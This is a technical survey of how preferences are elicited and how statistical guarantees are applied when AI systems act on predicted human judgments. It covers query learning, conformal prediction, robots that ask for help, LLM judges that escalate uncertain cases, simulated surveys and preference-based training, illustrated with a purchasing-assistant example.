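An observed rate of 14% could come from a perfect predictor of a manager with η = 14%, or from a predictor that is wrong on 14% of requests for a perfectly consistent manager. If η is 10%, the same observed rate gives e = 5%. The assistant can estimate η by repeating queries, but only if the manager doesn't answer by remembering what she said last time.

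Her usual answer may change over time. In Keswani and colleagues' study, some participants relied more heavily on their most important criterion in later sessions. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or have worked out what mattered to them. An assistant should probably ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't distinguish these explanations from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

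## How have randomly sampled questions been used to elicit preferences?

The assistant has to decide which questions to ask the manager. Researchers who study *preference elicitation*, finding out what people want by asking them, usually prefer to choose the questions, because one well-chosen question can reveal as much as many random ones. But chosen questions are not a random sample, so the held-out bounds don't apply to the answers. In this research, random questions are therefore most useful for checking what the assistant has learned.

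### A substitute for a question nobody can answer

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studied several kinds of question a learner might ask. A *membership query* is about a single case, such as whether the manager would approve a particular chair for $300. An *equivalence query* proposes a complete rule and asks whether it is exactly right. If it isn't, the person must supply a *counterexample*, a case the rule gets wrong.

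The manager can easily answer membership queries, but an equivalence query requires her to compare a rule with her own judgment on every possible request. Angluin accepts that it may be unreasonable to expect even an expert to answer such queries correctly, and instead has the learner draw random cases, ask about each one and compare the answers with its rule. If an answer contradicts the rule, the learner can use that counterexample to revise it. If none does, the learner stops and keeps the rule.

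The learner may test many rules before one passes, and each test gives a bad rule another chance to pass by luck. The tests therefore have to become stricter. For the i-th rule, the learner draws

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random cases. A rule with an error rate of ε or more passes this test with probability at most δ/2ⁱ. These probabilities add up to at most δ over any number of rounds, because δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ. With ε = δ = 0.05, the first rule needs 74 random cases, the second needs 88 and the tenth needs 199.

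Since each test uses new cases, the learner can design its next rule using all the earlier answers. The bound holds whether or not the learner can express the manager's true rule, but if it can't, it may keep finding counterexamples and never stop.

Membership queries help the learner find its next rule. Suppose the manager approves any request that meets at least one of several sets of conditions, such as "under $500 and from a listed vendor", and that no fact in the file counts against a request. Angluin's algorithm for this case starts with a rule that approves nothing. When it finds a request that the manager approves but its rule doesn't cover, it removes the favourable facts one at a time, asks whether she would still approve, and restores any fact whose removal changes her answer. The remaining facts are sufficient for approval, so the algorithm adds them to the rule as a new set of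 conditions.

For m sufficient sets and n facts, this takes at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries. With three sets and ten facts, the assistant needs at most 30 membership queries, plus up to 380 random cases in place of the four equivalence queries. Random cases alone would take about as many answers, because about 179 million rules have at most three sufficient sets, and the realizable formula gives 440 queries for a class of that size. Choosing the questions mainly saves computation. With 30 facts, a learner that searched the whole class would have to check more than 10²⁶ rules.

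These membership queries are about invented requests, which the learner must be able to describe. Angluin notes that this could be difficult for a system that studies X-rays of possible tumours, since it would have to simulate an X-ray with exactly the features its query requires.

Membership queries alone may not be enough to learn preferences exactly in a practical number of questions. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) explains one of Angluin's hard cases using shoes. A buyer is happy with any bundle that contains a matching pair, and with one secret bundle of exactly one shoe from each pair. With 20 pairs, a learner needs more than 500,000 membership queries on average to find the secret bundle. But if random bundles include each shoe with probability one half, the rule "accept any bundle with a matching pair" is wrong on only about one bundle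 in a trillion. A learner that doesn't need to be exactly right can accept this rule after 74 random questions.

### Good decisions without full knowledge

Blum and colleagues study *combinatorial auctions*, in which an auctioneer divides a set of items among bidders who care about combinations of items. The auctioneer can ask a bidder how much they would pay for a particular bundle, which is a membership query with a price as its answer. The auctioneer wants to find the division with the highest total value, and finding it may not require learning everyone's preferences.

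For example, suppose a collector will pay $100 for a complete set but at most $50 for an incomplete one, and the only other bidder will pay at most $50 even for the whole set. Any split is worth at most $100 to the two bidders combined, so the auctioneer can give everything to the collector without learning what either bidder would pay for smaller bundles.

Finding the best way to divide items between bidders can take far fewer queries than learning their preferences exactly. Blum and colleagues describe bidders who are happy with any bundle of at least a certain size, except for one secret bundle of exactly that size. With 16 items, learning one such bidder's preferences exactly can take at least 11,440 queries, but finding the best division between two of these bidders takes eight.

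In other cases, finding a good division is harder than predicting the bidders' answers. Suppose 400 items form a 20-by-20 grid. One bidder wants any complete row and the other wants any complete column. Every row crosses every column, so the auctioneer can't give one bidder a row and the other a column. However, each bidder would also accept one secret bundle, and the two secret bundles divide the items between them. Finding this division takes more than 500,000 queries on average. A predictor based only on the rows and columns would almost never be wrong about a random bundle, but it would miss the only division that satisfies both bidders.

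*Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2004) uses a more powerful question, the *demand query*. It gives a bidder a price for every bundle and proposes one of the bundles. The bidder either agrees that this bundle is the best buy at those prices or names a better one.

1. It estimates each bidder's values, using membership queries.
2. It calculates the best division according to those estimates. It also calculates prices at which each bidder should want their own share and no other division would bring in more revenue.
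3. It proposes the shares and prices to the bidders.
4. If everyone accepts, it stops. If someone names a better bundle, the estimate must be wrong about that bundle or the proposed one. The auctioneer asks for the bidder's values for both, corrects the estimate and starts again.

If everyone accepts, the division has the highest possible total value, even if the estimates are wrong about many other bundles. The total value is the bidders' surplus (what their bundles are worth to them minus what they pay) plus the auctioneer's revenue. Each bidder has confirmed that no other bundle would give them a larger surplus, and the auctioneer has calculated that no other division would bring in more revenue at these prices.

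This guarantee doesn't need a prior, a correct model of the bidders' values or a random sample, but it assumes that bidders answer honestly and that their surplus is value minus price. Bidders must also be able to identify their best buy, even when there are 20 items, which form more than a million bundles. Blum and colleagues prove that the grid problem remains hard with a simpler demand query, in which each item has a price instead of each bundle.

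The model still affects how many questions the auctioneer needs. If 20 items are for sale and a bidder wants any one of five particular bundles of them, the learning algorithm that Lahaie and Parkes adapt needs at most six equivalence queries and 100 membership queries to learn the bidder's values exactly. The auction may end much sooner, since it stops as soon as everyone accepts.

### Learning from purchases at random prices

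A learner can sometimes observe choices without asking any questions. In *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) study a customer who faces new prices and a new budget every day, drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution. The prices and budget act as the query, and the customer answers by buying the best bundle they can afford. The learner tries to predict future purchases.

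Finding a utility function that fits past purchases is not enough. Afriat's theorem implies that if any utility function that always values more goods can explain a finite set of purchases, then so can a concave one made of linear pieces, where concave means that extra units add less and less value. Assuming concavity therefore doesn't rule out any finite set of purchases that could be explained without it.

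Zadimoghaddam and Roth credit Beigman and Vohra (2006) with first posing the problem in terms of PAC learning. Beigman and Vohra proved that the class of all utility functions that assign higher utility to more goods has infinite complexity by a measure similar to the VC dimension, so no finite sample can ensure good predictions for every customer and every distribution of prices. They also showed that a finite sample is enough if a condition limits jumps in the customer's behaviour.

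Zadimoghaddam and Roth mainly consider *linear utility*, in which each unit of a good adds a fixed amount of value, whatever else the customer buys. Such a customer buys the goods with the most value per dollar first, until the money runs out. Suppose the manager buys all the toner on offer at $40 a cartridge and only some of the chairs at $100 each. A cartridge must then be worth at least 0.4 chairs to her. The algorithm keeps upper and lower limits on the relative value of every pair of goods and tightens them after each purchase.

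For d goods, this takes on the order of d² ln(d²/δ)/δ purchases, where δ is both the error rate and the chance of failure. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* reduces the dependence on the number of goods from d² to d. With ten goods and δ = 5%, the two formulas give about 15,200 and 660 purchases, leaving out constant factors. The paper also proves that any method needs a number of purchases at least proportional to d/ε, where ε is the error rate, so no method can do fundamentally better.

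The paper also considers other types of utility, and learners that can set the prices. In the table, b is the number of bits needed to write down the utility function's parameters. The figures leave out constants and logarithms.

| Type of utility | Assumption about the customer | Purchases at random prices | Purchases at chosen prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each unit of a good adds a fixed amount of value | d/ε | bd |
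| Piecewise linear | The value of an extra unit falls in up to κ steps for each good | κd/ε, if the length of each step is known | bκd |
| Constant elasticity of substitution | Goods replace or complement one another to a constant degree | d/ε, if that degree is known | Constant |
| Leontief | Goods are useful only in fixed proportions | Constant | Constant |

Leontief utility is easy to learn because a purchase reveals the proportions in which the buyer wants the goods. For instance, someone who builds bicycles buys two wheels for every frame, whatever the prices. When the learner chooses the prices, it can identify the utility function exactly, so those figures don't depend on ε.

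All these figures assume that the customer's utility belongs to the given type, though the paper notes that its methods extend to agnostic learning.

### What chosen questions can hide

Suppose the manager approves any request below some price limit, and prices in her file are spread evenly from $0 to $1,000. The assistant asks about a request at $500, then at $250 or $750 depending on her answer, and keeps halving the range. After five questions, the range is about $31 wide, so any limit within it is wrong on at most 3.1% of requests. If the assistant instead asked about random requests and used the highest price she approved as its limit, it would need 59 questions to be 95% confident of an error rate of at most 5%, because most random requests are far from the limit and the assistant learns little from them.

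But suppose the manager has two limits, $800 for listed vendors and $200 for the rest, and that half the requests at every price are from listed vendors. Her answers to the assistant's five questions will still fit a single limit, because each question is about a price inside the remaining range, where either answer is consistent with the earlier ones. However, any single limit between $200 and $800 is wrong on 30% of requests, and any other limit is worse. The assistant could keep halving the range forever without discovering this. If it tested its limit on ten random requests, it would have a 97% chance of finding at least one mistake.

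The assistant can get the benefits of both chosen and random questions by using five chosen ones to find a limit and 59 random ones to test it. If the test finds no mistakes, the error rate is at most 5% with 95% confidence, however the manager makes decisions. If there are mistakes, the assistant may learn from them that vendors matter. It can then choose new questions to find the two limits and draw a new random sample to test them.

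More complicated models of preference make chosen questions more valuable. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, study preferences that depend on other choices. In their example, a woman always prefers black jackets and trousers to white ones, but she prefers a red shirt if her jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they don't. A *conditional preference network* records these preferences and the dependencies between them. The learner has to work out the dependencies, perhaps among thousands of attributes, only a few of which matter.

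Koriche and Zanuttini prove that equivalence queries alone are not enough to learn conditional preference networks efficiently, even when the dependencies between attributes contain no loops. With membership queries as well, the number of questions grows in proportion to the size of the network and only logarithmically with the number of attributes. They conclude that efficient learning in large domains requires the learner to choose questions actively.

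The theorem about preference networks concerns exact learning from counterexamples that may be as unhelpful as possible, so it doesn't show that random questions are inadequate for predicting most of a person's choices. Random counterexamples may be more informative. In an example from Angluin, identifying one secret string of n bits can take 2ⁿ − 1 equivalence queries, but the number of random examples needed for a PAC guarantee grows only in proportion to n.

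Random comparisons can be difficult to answer. Koriche and Zanuttini cite earlier work showing that people can meaningfully compare two options only if the options differ in very few attributes. Their algorithm for loop-free networks asks about pairs that differ in one attribute. If each option has ten yes-or-no attributes and every combination is equally likely, two random options will differ in five attributes on average. A test on such pairs may measure the manager's confusion as well as the predictor's accuracy.

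### Choosing questions for the worst case

Surveys often include only about ten comparisons, to avoid tiring people. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, try to make the best recommendation possible after so few questions. One of their applications is helping a homelessness agency in Los Angeles choose a policy for allocating scarce housing. They describe each policy by its scores on several attributes and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the scores. The weights are unknown, but each answer rules some of them out. Their method chooses questions to raise the utility it can guarantee for its recommendation.

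Suppose the manager must choose a supplier, and her utility is w × speed + (1 − w) × cheapness for some w between 0 and 1. Supplier A scores 1 for speed and 0 for cheapness, supplier B scores 0 and 1, and supplier C scores 0.4 on both. Before asking anything, the assistant should recommend C, because its utility is always 0.4, while the utility of A or B could be 0.

If the assistant asks the manager to choose between A and B, the supplier she chooses is guaranteed to give her a utility of at least 0.5, because choosing A means that w is at least 0.5 and choosing B means that it is at most 0.5. Asking about A and C might not help. If she prefers A, w could be as low as 0.4, so the assistant still can't guarantee more than 0.4. The same is true of asking about B and C if she prefers B. A question chosen at random from the three would therefore be the best one only a third of the time.

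In simulations, Vayanos and colleagues found that their method outperformed existing ones on worst-case utility, on regret (how far the recommendation falls short of the best option) and on the rank of the recommended option. But if the manager also cares about how suppliers treat their workers, the guaranteed 0.5 may not describe her true utility for the recommendation. The method allows answers to deviate from the weighted sum by a limited total amount, but someone has to set that limit, and the answers used to fit the weights may not show when it is too small.

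### Testing the methods on people

Simulated people follow whatever utility model the researcher gives them, so simulations like these can't show whether the model fits real people. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl et al., 2023) tested the robust method on 193 online workers. The workers compared policies for allocating scarce critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. The researchers built the policies from British data and described them using measures of efficiency and fairness.

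Each participant answered a set of questions chosen by the robust method and an equal number of random questions. The two sets came in random order, with unrelated questions in between to clear the participant's memory. Each set led to a recommended policy, and the participant then chose between the two. Johnston and colleagues report that the robust method outperformed random questions by 21% at recommending policies with higher utility.

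The final choice is a useful check because it doesn't require anyone's utility to be a weighted sum. It also compares the methods within each person, so differences between people can't explain the result. But it shows only which recommendation a person prefers, and both could be poor. The participants were online workers, and doctors or hospital managers might answer differently.

The random questions in such a study could also be held out to test a utility function fitted to the same person's answers to the chosen questions. But with only ten random questions, even if the function predicts every answer correctly, the 95% upper bound on its error rate for that person is 26%.

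Market researchers use a similar check in *conjoint analysis*, which estimates how much people value each attribute of a product from their choices between products. A *holdout task* is a question not used to fit the model. Johnston and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 330 people gave their preferences about laptop bags. Its researchers tested the estimated utilities on randomly chosen holdout tasks and on each person's favourite from five random bags.

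A holdout task should involve the kind of choice the model will have to predict. Suppose a model is wrong about 2% of random pairs of bags. Five bags form ten pairs, and the model can pick the wrong favourite only if it is wrong about at least one of those pairs. By the union bound, its error rate for favourites is at most 20%, assuming that a person's favourite is the bag they would choose over each of the others. If the model is wrong about 10% of pairs, the same bound is 100%, which is useless. Testing the model directly on random groups of five avoids this problem.

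Random questions can also help researchers understand a population. Johnston and colleagues cite the Moral Machine, a website that asked people how a self-driving car should behave in dilemmas with randomly chosen features. Because the features were random, the researchers behind it could estimate how each one affected people's choices without assuming any particular form of utility. These estimates are averages over the people who answered, and may be a poor guide to any one person.

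### Shortlists and rankings

A recommendation is often a list of options, and conformal prediction can provide guarantees for lists too. Suppose the manager's department has held 99 tenders, with eight bids in each, and that these tenders and the next one are exchangeable. A predictor fitted to other data ranks the bids in each tender by her predicted preference. The score for a tender is the position of her actual favourite in this ranking. If the 90th smallest score is 3, a shortlist of the predictor's top three bids will include her favourite in the next tender with probability at least 90%.

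The manager may instead want a list of mostly good items. The 2022 method for recommendation lists by Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues limits the expected share of unwanted items in such a list. An assistant could use it to suggest several purchases while limiting how many she would refuse.

The guarantee can also cover a complete ranking. The score for a past tender is then the largest number of places by which the predictor misplaced any bid. If the 90th smallest score is 2, then with probability at least 90%, every bid in the next tender will be within two places of its predicted position. This leaves 400 of the 40,320 possible rankings of eight bids. To calibrate this guarantee, the manager has to rank every bid in 99 tenders instead of just naming her favourites.

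### A short exam for the assistant

The manager could also question the assistant to find out whether it shares her preferences. AI researchers call this problem *value alignment verification*, and they look for a short exam that an agent can pass only if its values match the person's.

Suppose the manager ranks all 10,000 requests by value for money and approves those above a cutoff. If the assistant uses the same ranking but may have a different cutoff, she needs to ask it about only two requests, the worst one she would approve and the best one she would refuse. If the assistant is right about both, its cutoff lies between them, so it agrees with her about every request in the file.

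This conclusion depends on the assistant using the manager's ranking. An assistant that decides by vendor could also get both questions right but be wrong about thousands of other requests. If the manager doesn't know how the assistant decides, she needs to test it on held-out random requests instead, and she would need at least 299 of them to bound its error rate at 1%.

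## How do AI systems use these guarantees to act on predicted human judgments?

Even with a bound on its error rate, the assistant has to choose what to do with a request it finds doubtful. It could ask the manager what she meant, leave the decision to her, or guess and accept that some guesses will be wrong. Researchers have built systems that do each of these with a statistical guarantee, mostly using language models as the predictors. The guarantees differ in what they cover, so "90% agreement" may refer to every request, only the requests the system decides by itself, or one fixed dataset.

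### Asking what an instruction means

Suppose the manager writes "order more of those chairs", and she has bought two models before. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that receive ambiguous instructions like this. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

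A language model proposes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and the system removes those that fall below a conformal threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

Ren and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 400 randomly drawn scenarios, labelling the correct action in each, which took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks. This guarantees, with 99% probability over the calibration sample, that the robot completes at least a chosen share of new scenarios from the same distribution. With 400 scenarios, a target of 85% requires aiming for average coverage of about 89%, to allow for an unlucky sample.

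Tasks with several steps are harder because the robot's early actions affect what it sees later. Ren and colleagues therefore treat each whole task as one data point, scored by the lowest probability the model gave to the correct action at any step. If 85% of tasks score above the threshold, the correct action stays in the set at every step of those tasks. If each step of a five-step task were calibrated separately, each would need 97% coverage to guarantee the same 85% through the union bound.

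Across several simulated and real settings, KnowNo reduced the need for human help by 10–24% compared with baseline methods. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of 50 trials and asked for help on 58% of steps. A rival method, tuned to make equally good plans, asked on 72% of steps, and a robot that never asked completed only 38% of trials. A weaker language model makes the robot ask more often but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the last two options on the list, but the robot using it still met an 85% target in a kitchen test by asking for help in 86% of scenarios.

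The guarantee assumes that the person always picks the right option when it is in the set. If the robot asks in 60% of scenarios and the person chooses wrongly in a tenth of those, the success rate could fall by six percentage points. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action.

KnowNo can also ask for help too often. Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, tested it with GPT-4 on household tasks that included safety hazards. With a target success rate of 85%, it asked for help on 51.3% of the unambiguous instructions. Their method retrieves worked examples of reasoning about similar instructions and has the model explain which options are valid before the conformal step. This reduced needless questions to 6.4% and raised the success rate from 84.5% to 87.5%.

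Liang and colleagues also found that when the robot was certain enough to act without asking, it was wrong 35.3% of the time with KnowNo and 21.6% of the time with their method. Both rates can exceed 15% under an 85% guarantee because the guarantee averages over all scenarios, including those where a person makes the final choice.

The best results came from leaving out the conformal step and having the model list the valid options directly. This version succeeded in 96.5% of 200 test scenarios, asked no needless questions and was wrong 3.8% of the time when certain. Liang and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a trade-off because the direct version has no guarantee, but a held-out test can provide one. Seven failures in 200 scenarios give a 95% upper bound of about 6.5% on the failure rate, if nobody used those scenarios to design the method. The conformal version's advantage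 is that the user can set the success rate in advance.

### Deciding only the confident cases

Developers often use a language model as a judge that compares two pieces of text in place of a human reader. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let the judge decide only when its confidence is above a threshold. They choose the threshold so that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample,

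P(the judge agrees with people | its confidence is above the threshold) ≥ 1 − α.

The purchasing assistant could use the same method. Suppose it has predicted the manager's answers to 500 randomly drawn requests, with a confidence score for each, and she has answered them all. The target is at least 90% agreement with her on the requests the assistant decides, with an accepted risk of 10% that the guarantee is wrong. The assistant lists some confidence thresholds in advance and tests them from the strictest down, using the exact binomial bound.

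| Confidence at least | Requests | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound (90% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 11 | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| 0.85 | 280 | 19 | 6.8% | 9.1% |
| 0.80 | 350 | 29 | 8.3% | 10.5% |

The fourth threshold fails because its upper bound is above 10%, although its observed rate is not. The assistant therefore stops and uses 0.85. It will decide about 56% of future requests and leave the rest to the manager. If at most 10% of its decisions are wrong, it goes against her wishes on at most about 5.6% of all requests.

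This procedure is called *fixed-sequence testing*. Like Candès and colleagues' search for an uncertainty threshold, it needs no union bound, because it can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes. The first threshold has to keep at least 22 requests, because with fewer, even perfect agreement would leave the bound above 10%.

Jung and colleagues calibrated on 500 human preferences and repeated each experiment over 1,000 random splits of the data. When judging summaries with a target of 90% agreement, their system reached the target in 90.8% of splits and decided 55.7% of the comparisons. They also tried choosing the loosest threshold with an observed disagreement rate below 10%, without calculating a bound. With GPT-4 as the judge, this reached the target in only 47.5% of splits.

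The number of cases the judge can decide depends on how well its confidence predicts agreement. Jung and colleagues found that models were overconfident, both in the probabilities they assigned to their answers and in their stated confidence. They instead prompted the model several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaged the results. This roughly halved GPT-4's calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its rate of agreement.

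The system can also start with a cheap model and pass a comparison to a stronger one only when the cheap model's confidence is too low. In a test on chatbot conversations, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the combined system decided 63.2% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of data splits. GPT-4 made 17.5% of those decisions.

People also disagreed more about the comparisons that the system left undecided. On average, 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on these, compared with 90.2% on the ones it decided. The guarantee covers only the decided comparisons, which tend to be less controversial, so the judge's agreement with people on them is poor evidence of how it would do on the others.

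The guarantees assume that new comparisons come from the same distribution as the calibration sample. This is the assumption most likely to fail, because developers often want to judge the outputs of a new model. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating on the outputs of one group of chatbots and judging those of another. The system still reached its targets in more than 90% of splits. This is encouraging for a change of chatbot, but it doesn't show whether the system would do as well with a new subject or a new group of users.

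### Settling for an average guarantee

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, object that exact bounds leave too many cases undecided. They choose the loosest threshold for which

(disagreements) − α × (accepted judgments) ≤ −1.

In the table's last row, this gives 29 − 0.1 × 350 = −6, so the assistant could use a threshold of 0.80 and decide 70% of requests instead of 56%.

Language-model judges often favour whichever response comes first. To account for this when measuring uncertainty, the method presents each pair in both orders and averages the judge's two probabilities. If the judge picks the first response both times, the average is close to 50% and the judgment counts as uncertain. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial systems don't provide.

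Badshah and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 human-labelled comparisons with a target error rate of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, the average error rate among accepted judgments was between 9.7% and 9.9% for each of four models on each of three datasets. The share of comparisons accepted ranged from 24.6% for the smallest model on the hardest dataset to 98.3% for a larger model on the easiest.

Like marginal coverage, the guarantee holds on average over calibration samples. Because the average error rate is this close to 10%, many individual samples lead to error rates above 10%.

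Their theorem assumes only exchangeability, which isn't quite enough. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of comparisons and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. There is an 11% chance that its ten most confident calibration judgments are all correct, in which case the rule accepts a threshold (0 − 0.1 × 10 = −1). But whatever the threshold, 20% of the accepted judgments are wrong, not 10%. Jung and colleagues' guarantee allows for such cases because it can fail with probability δ. The experiments suggest that the problem is small when the confidence is informative and the calibration sample is large.

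An assistant could also use Sheng and colleagues' conformal intervals for human ratings to decide when to act, for example by approving a request only if the whole interval is above 3. But the intervals could miss the human's rating more often on the approved requests than on others, so running a threshold test on those requests would be safer.

### Choosing one of many candidates

A judge may have to pick the best of ten responses instead of the better of two. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, argue that confidence becomes a poor guide as the number of candidates grows, because the model has to divide its probability among all of them. They propose two stages. Conformal prediction first produces a shortlist that contains the person's favourite with probability 1 − α. The judge then picks one response from the shortlist if its lead over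 the others is large enough, and otherwise makes no decision. A threshold test limits its error rate to ε when the favourite is on the shortlist. Together, the stages are meant to ensure agreement of at least

(1 − ε)(1 − α),

which is 81% if ε and α are both 10%.

Multiplying the two numbers requires an extra assumption, because the shortlist contains the favourite in 90% of all cases but the judge decides only some of them. If the judge decides 40% of cases, and these include every case where the shortlist misses the favourite, a quarter of the shortlists it uses are bad, and agreement could be as low as 0.9 × 75% = 67.5%. Li and colleagues assume that shortlists don't get worse as the judge's lead grows, and their data support this. A developer could avoid the assumption by fixing the shortlist rule on separate data, then running the threshold test on the judge's final choices and counting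 every bad shortlist as a mistake.

One test used ten candidate summaries, about 1,500 calibration examples and a target of 81% agreement with people. When the strongest judge decided every case, it agreed with people on 58% of them. The two-stage method decided 70% of cases and reached the target in 96.8% of random splits. A single threshold based on the same measure of confidence decided 56% of cases and reached the target in 76.4% of splits.

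Li and colleagues blame the single threshold's failures on the weaker link between confidence and agreement, but the argument for fixed-sequence testing doesn't rely on that link. If confidence is a poor guide to agreement, the test should stop early and leave more cases undecided, but any threshold it accepts should still meet the target with the stated probability. Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. For one small judge with a single threshold, agreement averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that mean and standard deviation, agreement can reach 81% in at most about a third of splits, but the reported share is 54%. The size of the two-stage method's advantage is therefore uncertain.

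### Labelling a whole dataset

Sometimes every case needs an answer, either from the AI or from the person. Suppose the manager wants all 10,000 requests in last year's file marked "approve" or "refuse", with at most 5% of the labels wrong. In Candès and colleagues' method, the assistant labels the requests it is sure about and asks her about the rest. The method guarantees with 95% probability that the errors stay within her limit.

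The assistant bounds its mistakes using a random sample of the requests it has to label, so the guarantee holds even if the manager's standards drifted during the year or one request influenced the next. However, the guarantee doesn't cover next year's requests.

Candès and colleagues tested the method on datasets that already had expert labels. The "budget saved" is the share of items for which the method didn't need an expert label.

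| Task | Model's error rate alone | Budget saved with a 5% error limit |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 13.8% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% |
| Objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 21.7% | 59.6% |

With savings of this size, the manager would still have to answer between 4,000 and 8,600 of her 10,000 requests. A simpler rule is to ask an expert whenever the model's stated uncertainty is at least 10%. This saved more than the guaranteed method on global warming and misinformation, but its error rates of 10.1% and 7.1% were above the limit. On political bias, it happened to stay within the limit and saved slightly more. Without expert labels, a user couldn't know whether the rule had stayed within the limit.

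Better measures of uncertainty save more expert labels. To label articles for political bias, Candès and colleagues trained a router to send each article to either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to estimate how uncertain the chosen model's label was. This saved 41.6% of expert labels, compared with 13.8% for GPT-4o alone and 8.4% for Claude alone.

The 5% limit applies to the whole dataset, including the expert labels. If the model labels only 14% of the items, the guarantee allows more than a third of the model's labels to be wrong. Someone who intends to use the model's labels without the expert labels needs a selective guarantee like Jung and colleagues'.

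The guarantee also assumes that the expert's label is correct. This assumption is reasonable when the aim is to reproduce one manager's decisions, though she may answer some requests differently on another day. It is more doubtful for a question like political bias, where another expert might have chosen a different label.

### Simulating a survey

A company may want to know what share of its 500 managers would approve a new kind of purchase. It could prompt a language model to answer as each of thousands of imaginary managers, but the simulated answers may be systematically wrong. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which 40% of people would say yes to a question, but 60% of the model's simulated people do. With only a few simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide and contains the true 40%. As the number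 of answers grows, the interval narrows around 60%, and in this example it excludes 40% from about 18 answers onwards.

Their solution is to limit how many simulated answers the analyst uses. For k answers with a yes-share of y, the 95% interval is

y ± 1.96 × √(y(1 − y)) × √(C/k),

where C is a number above 1 that widens the interval. Suppose the simulated share is 60% and C is 2. With 10,000 answers, the interval runs from 58.6% to 61.4%, while with 50 it runs from 41% to 79%. The wider interval may be the more honest one.

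To choose k, the analyst uses past survey questions that real people have answered. For each possible k, they check how often the simulated interval misses the real respondents' average. They then pick the largest k for which the interval misses on at most 2.5% of past questions, both at that k and at every smaller one. The limit is 2.5% instead of 5% because the real average is only an estimate of the true share. When an interval misses the true share, the real average is about equally likely to fall on either side of that share. If it falls on the side away from the interval, the interval misses it too, so the check detects at least about half the misses.

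For a new question drawn from the same distribution as m past ones, the interval contains the true share with probability of at least about

1 − α − √(2/m).

With α = 5%, this guarantees 85% coverage with 200 past questions and 90% with 800. The guarantee holds for any language model, because a poor model leads to a small k and a wide interval.

The chosen k also measures how faithful the simulation is. Huang and colleagues imagine that the model contains a hidden group of real people, drawn at random from the population, and answers each prompt with the response of one of them. If the group has 50 members, even 10,000 prompts only reveal what those 50 think. Under this assumption, they prove that k approximates the size of the group. In their experiments on social opinions and educational tests, k varied considerably across models and subject areas.

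The guarantee's weak point is that it requires the new question to come from the same distribution as the old ones. Companies run surveys partly because something new has come up, and a question about a new kind of purchase may differ from all the past ones in ways that affect the simulation. The coverage also holds only on average over questions.

### Training on preferences

In the applications described so far, the system uses the guarantee to decide what to do with a finished predictor. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a guarantee while training a language model. It starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices between responses without first building a separate reward model. DPO can overfit to noisy choices because it trains the model to favor the preferred response as strongly as possible, even when the evidence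 for that preference is weak.

Their method has four steps:

1. It trains a pilot model on some of the labelled comparisons.
2. It calibrates the pilot on other labelled comparisons, to produce conformal sets for which response a person will prefer.
3. It converts each set into a range of possible differences in reward between the responses.
4. It trains the final model on new, unlabelled pairs of responses, choosing the model that does best if the true difference is the least favourable one in each range.

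The third step relies on the Boltzmann formula from the start of this report, which researchers call the Bradley–Terry model when it describes choices between two options. Suppose the conformal sets miss at most 2% of people's choices on average. The formula determines the chance of a miss on each comparison from the true difference in reward. These chances average at most 2%, so they exceed 10% on at most a fifth of comparisons. If a set contains only response A, the method keeps the differences that give A at least a 90% chance of being chosen, which are those with βu of at least 2.2. The resulting ranges contain the true difference for at least 80% of comparisons.

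This guarantee is not prior-free. The conformal sets for people's choices are valid without any theory of how people choose, but the ranges for the rewards require the formula to be correct. Liu and colleagues calculate how much an error in it matters. Let γ be the miss rate of the conformal sets, α the intended miss rate of the ranges, and Δ the average gap between people's true choice probabilities and those the formula gives. The ranges then miss the true difference with probability at most

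α(1 + Δ/γ).

In the example, α is 20% and γ is 2%. If the formula's probabilities are off by two percentage points on average, the bound on the miss rate doubles to 40%, and at eight points it reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. This gap is hard to measure when each comparison has only one person's answer.

The caution built into the fourth step also introduces bias. When a set contains only A, training pushes the model towards a 90% preference for A, even if people would choose A every time. When a set contains both responses, training pushes the model towards indifference. Liu and colleagues prove that, in some cases, this bias persists no matter how many unlabelled examples the method uses.

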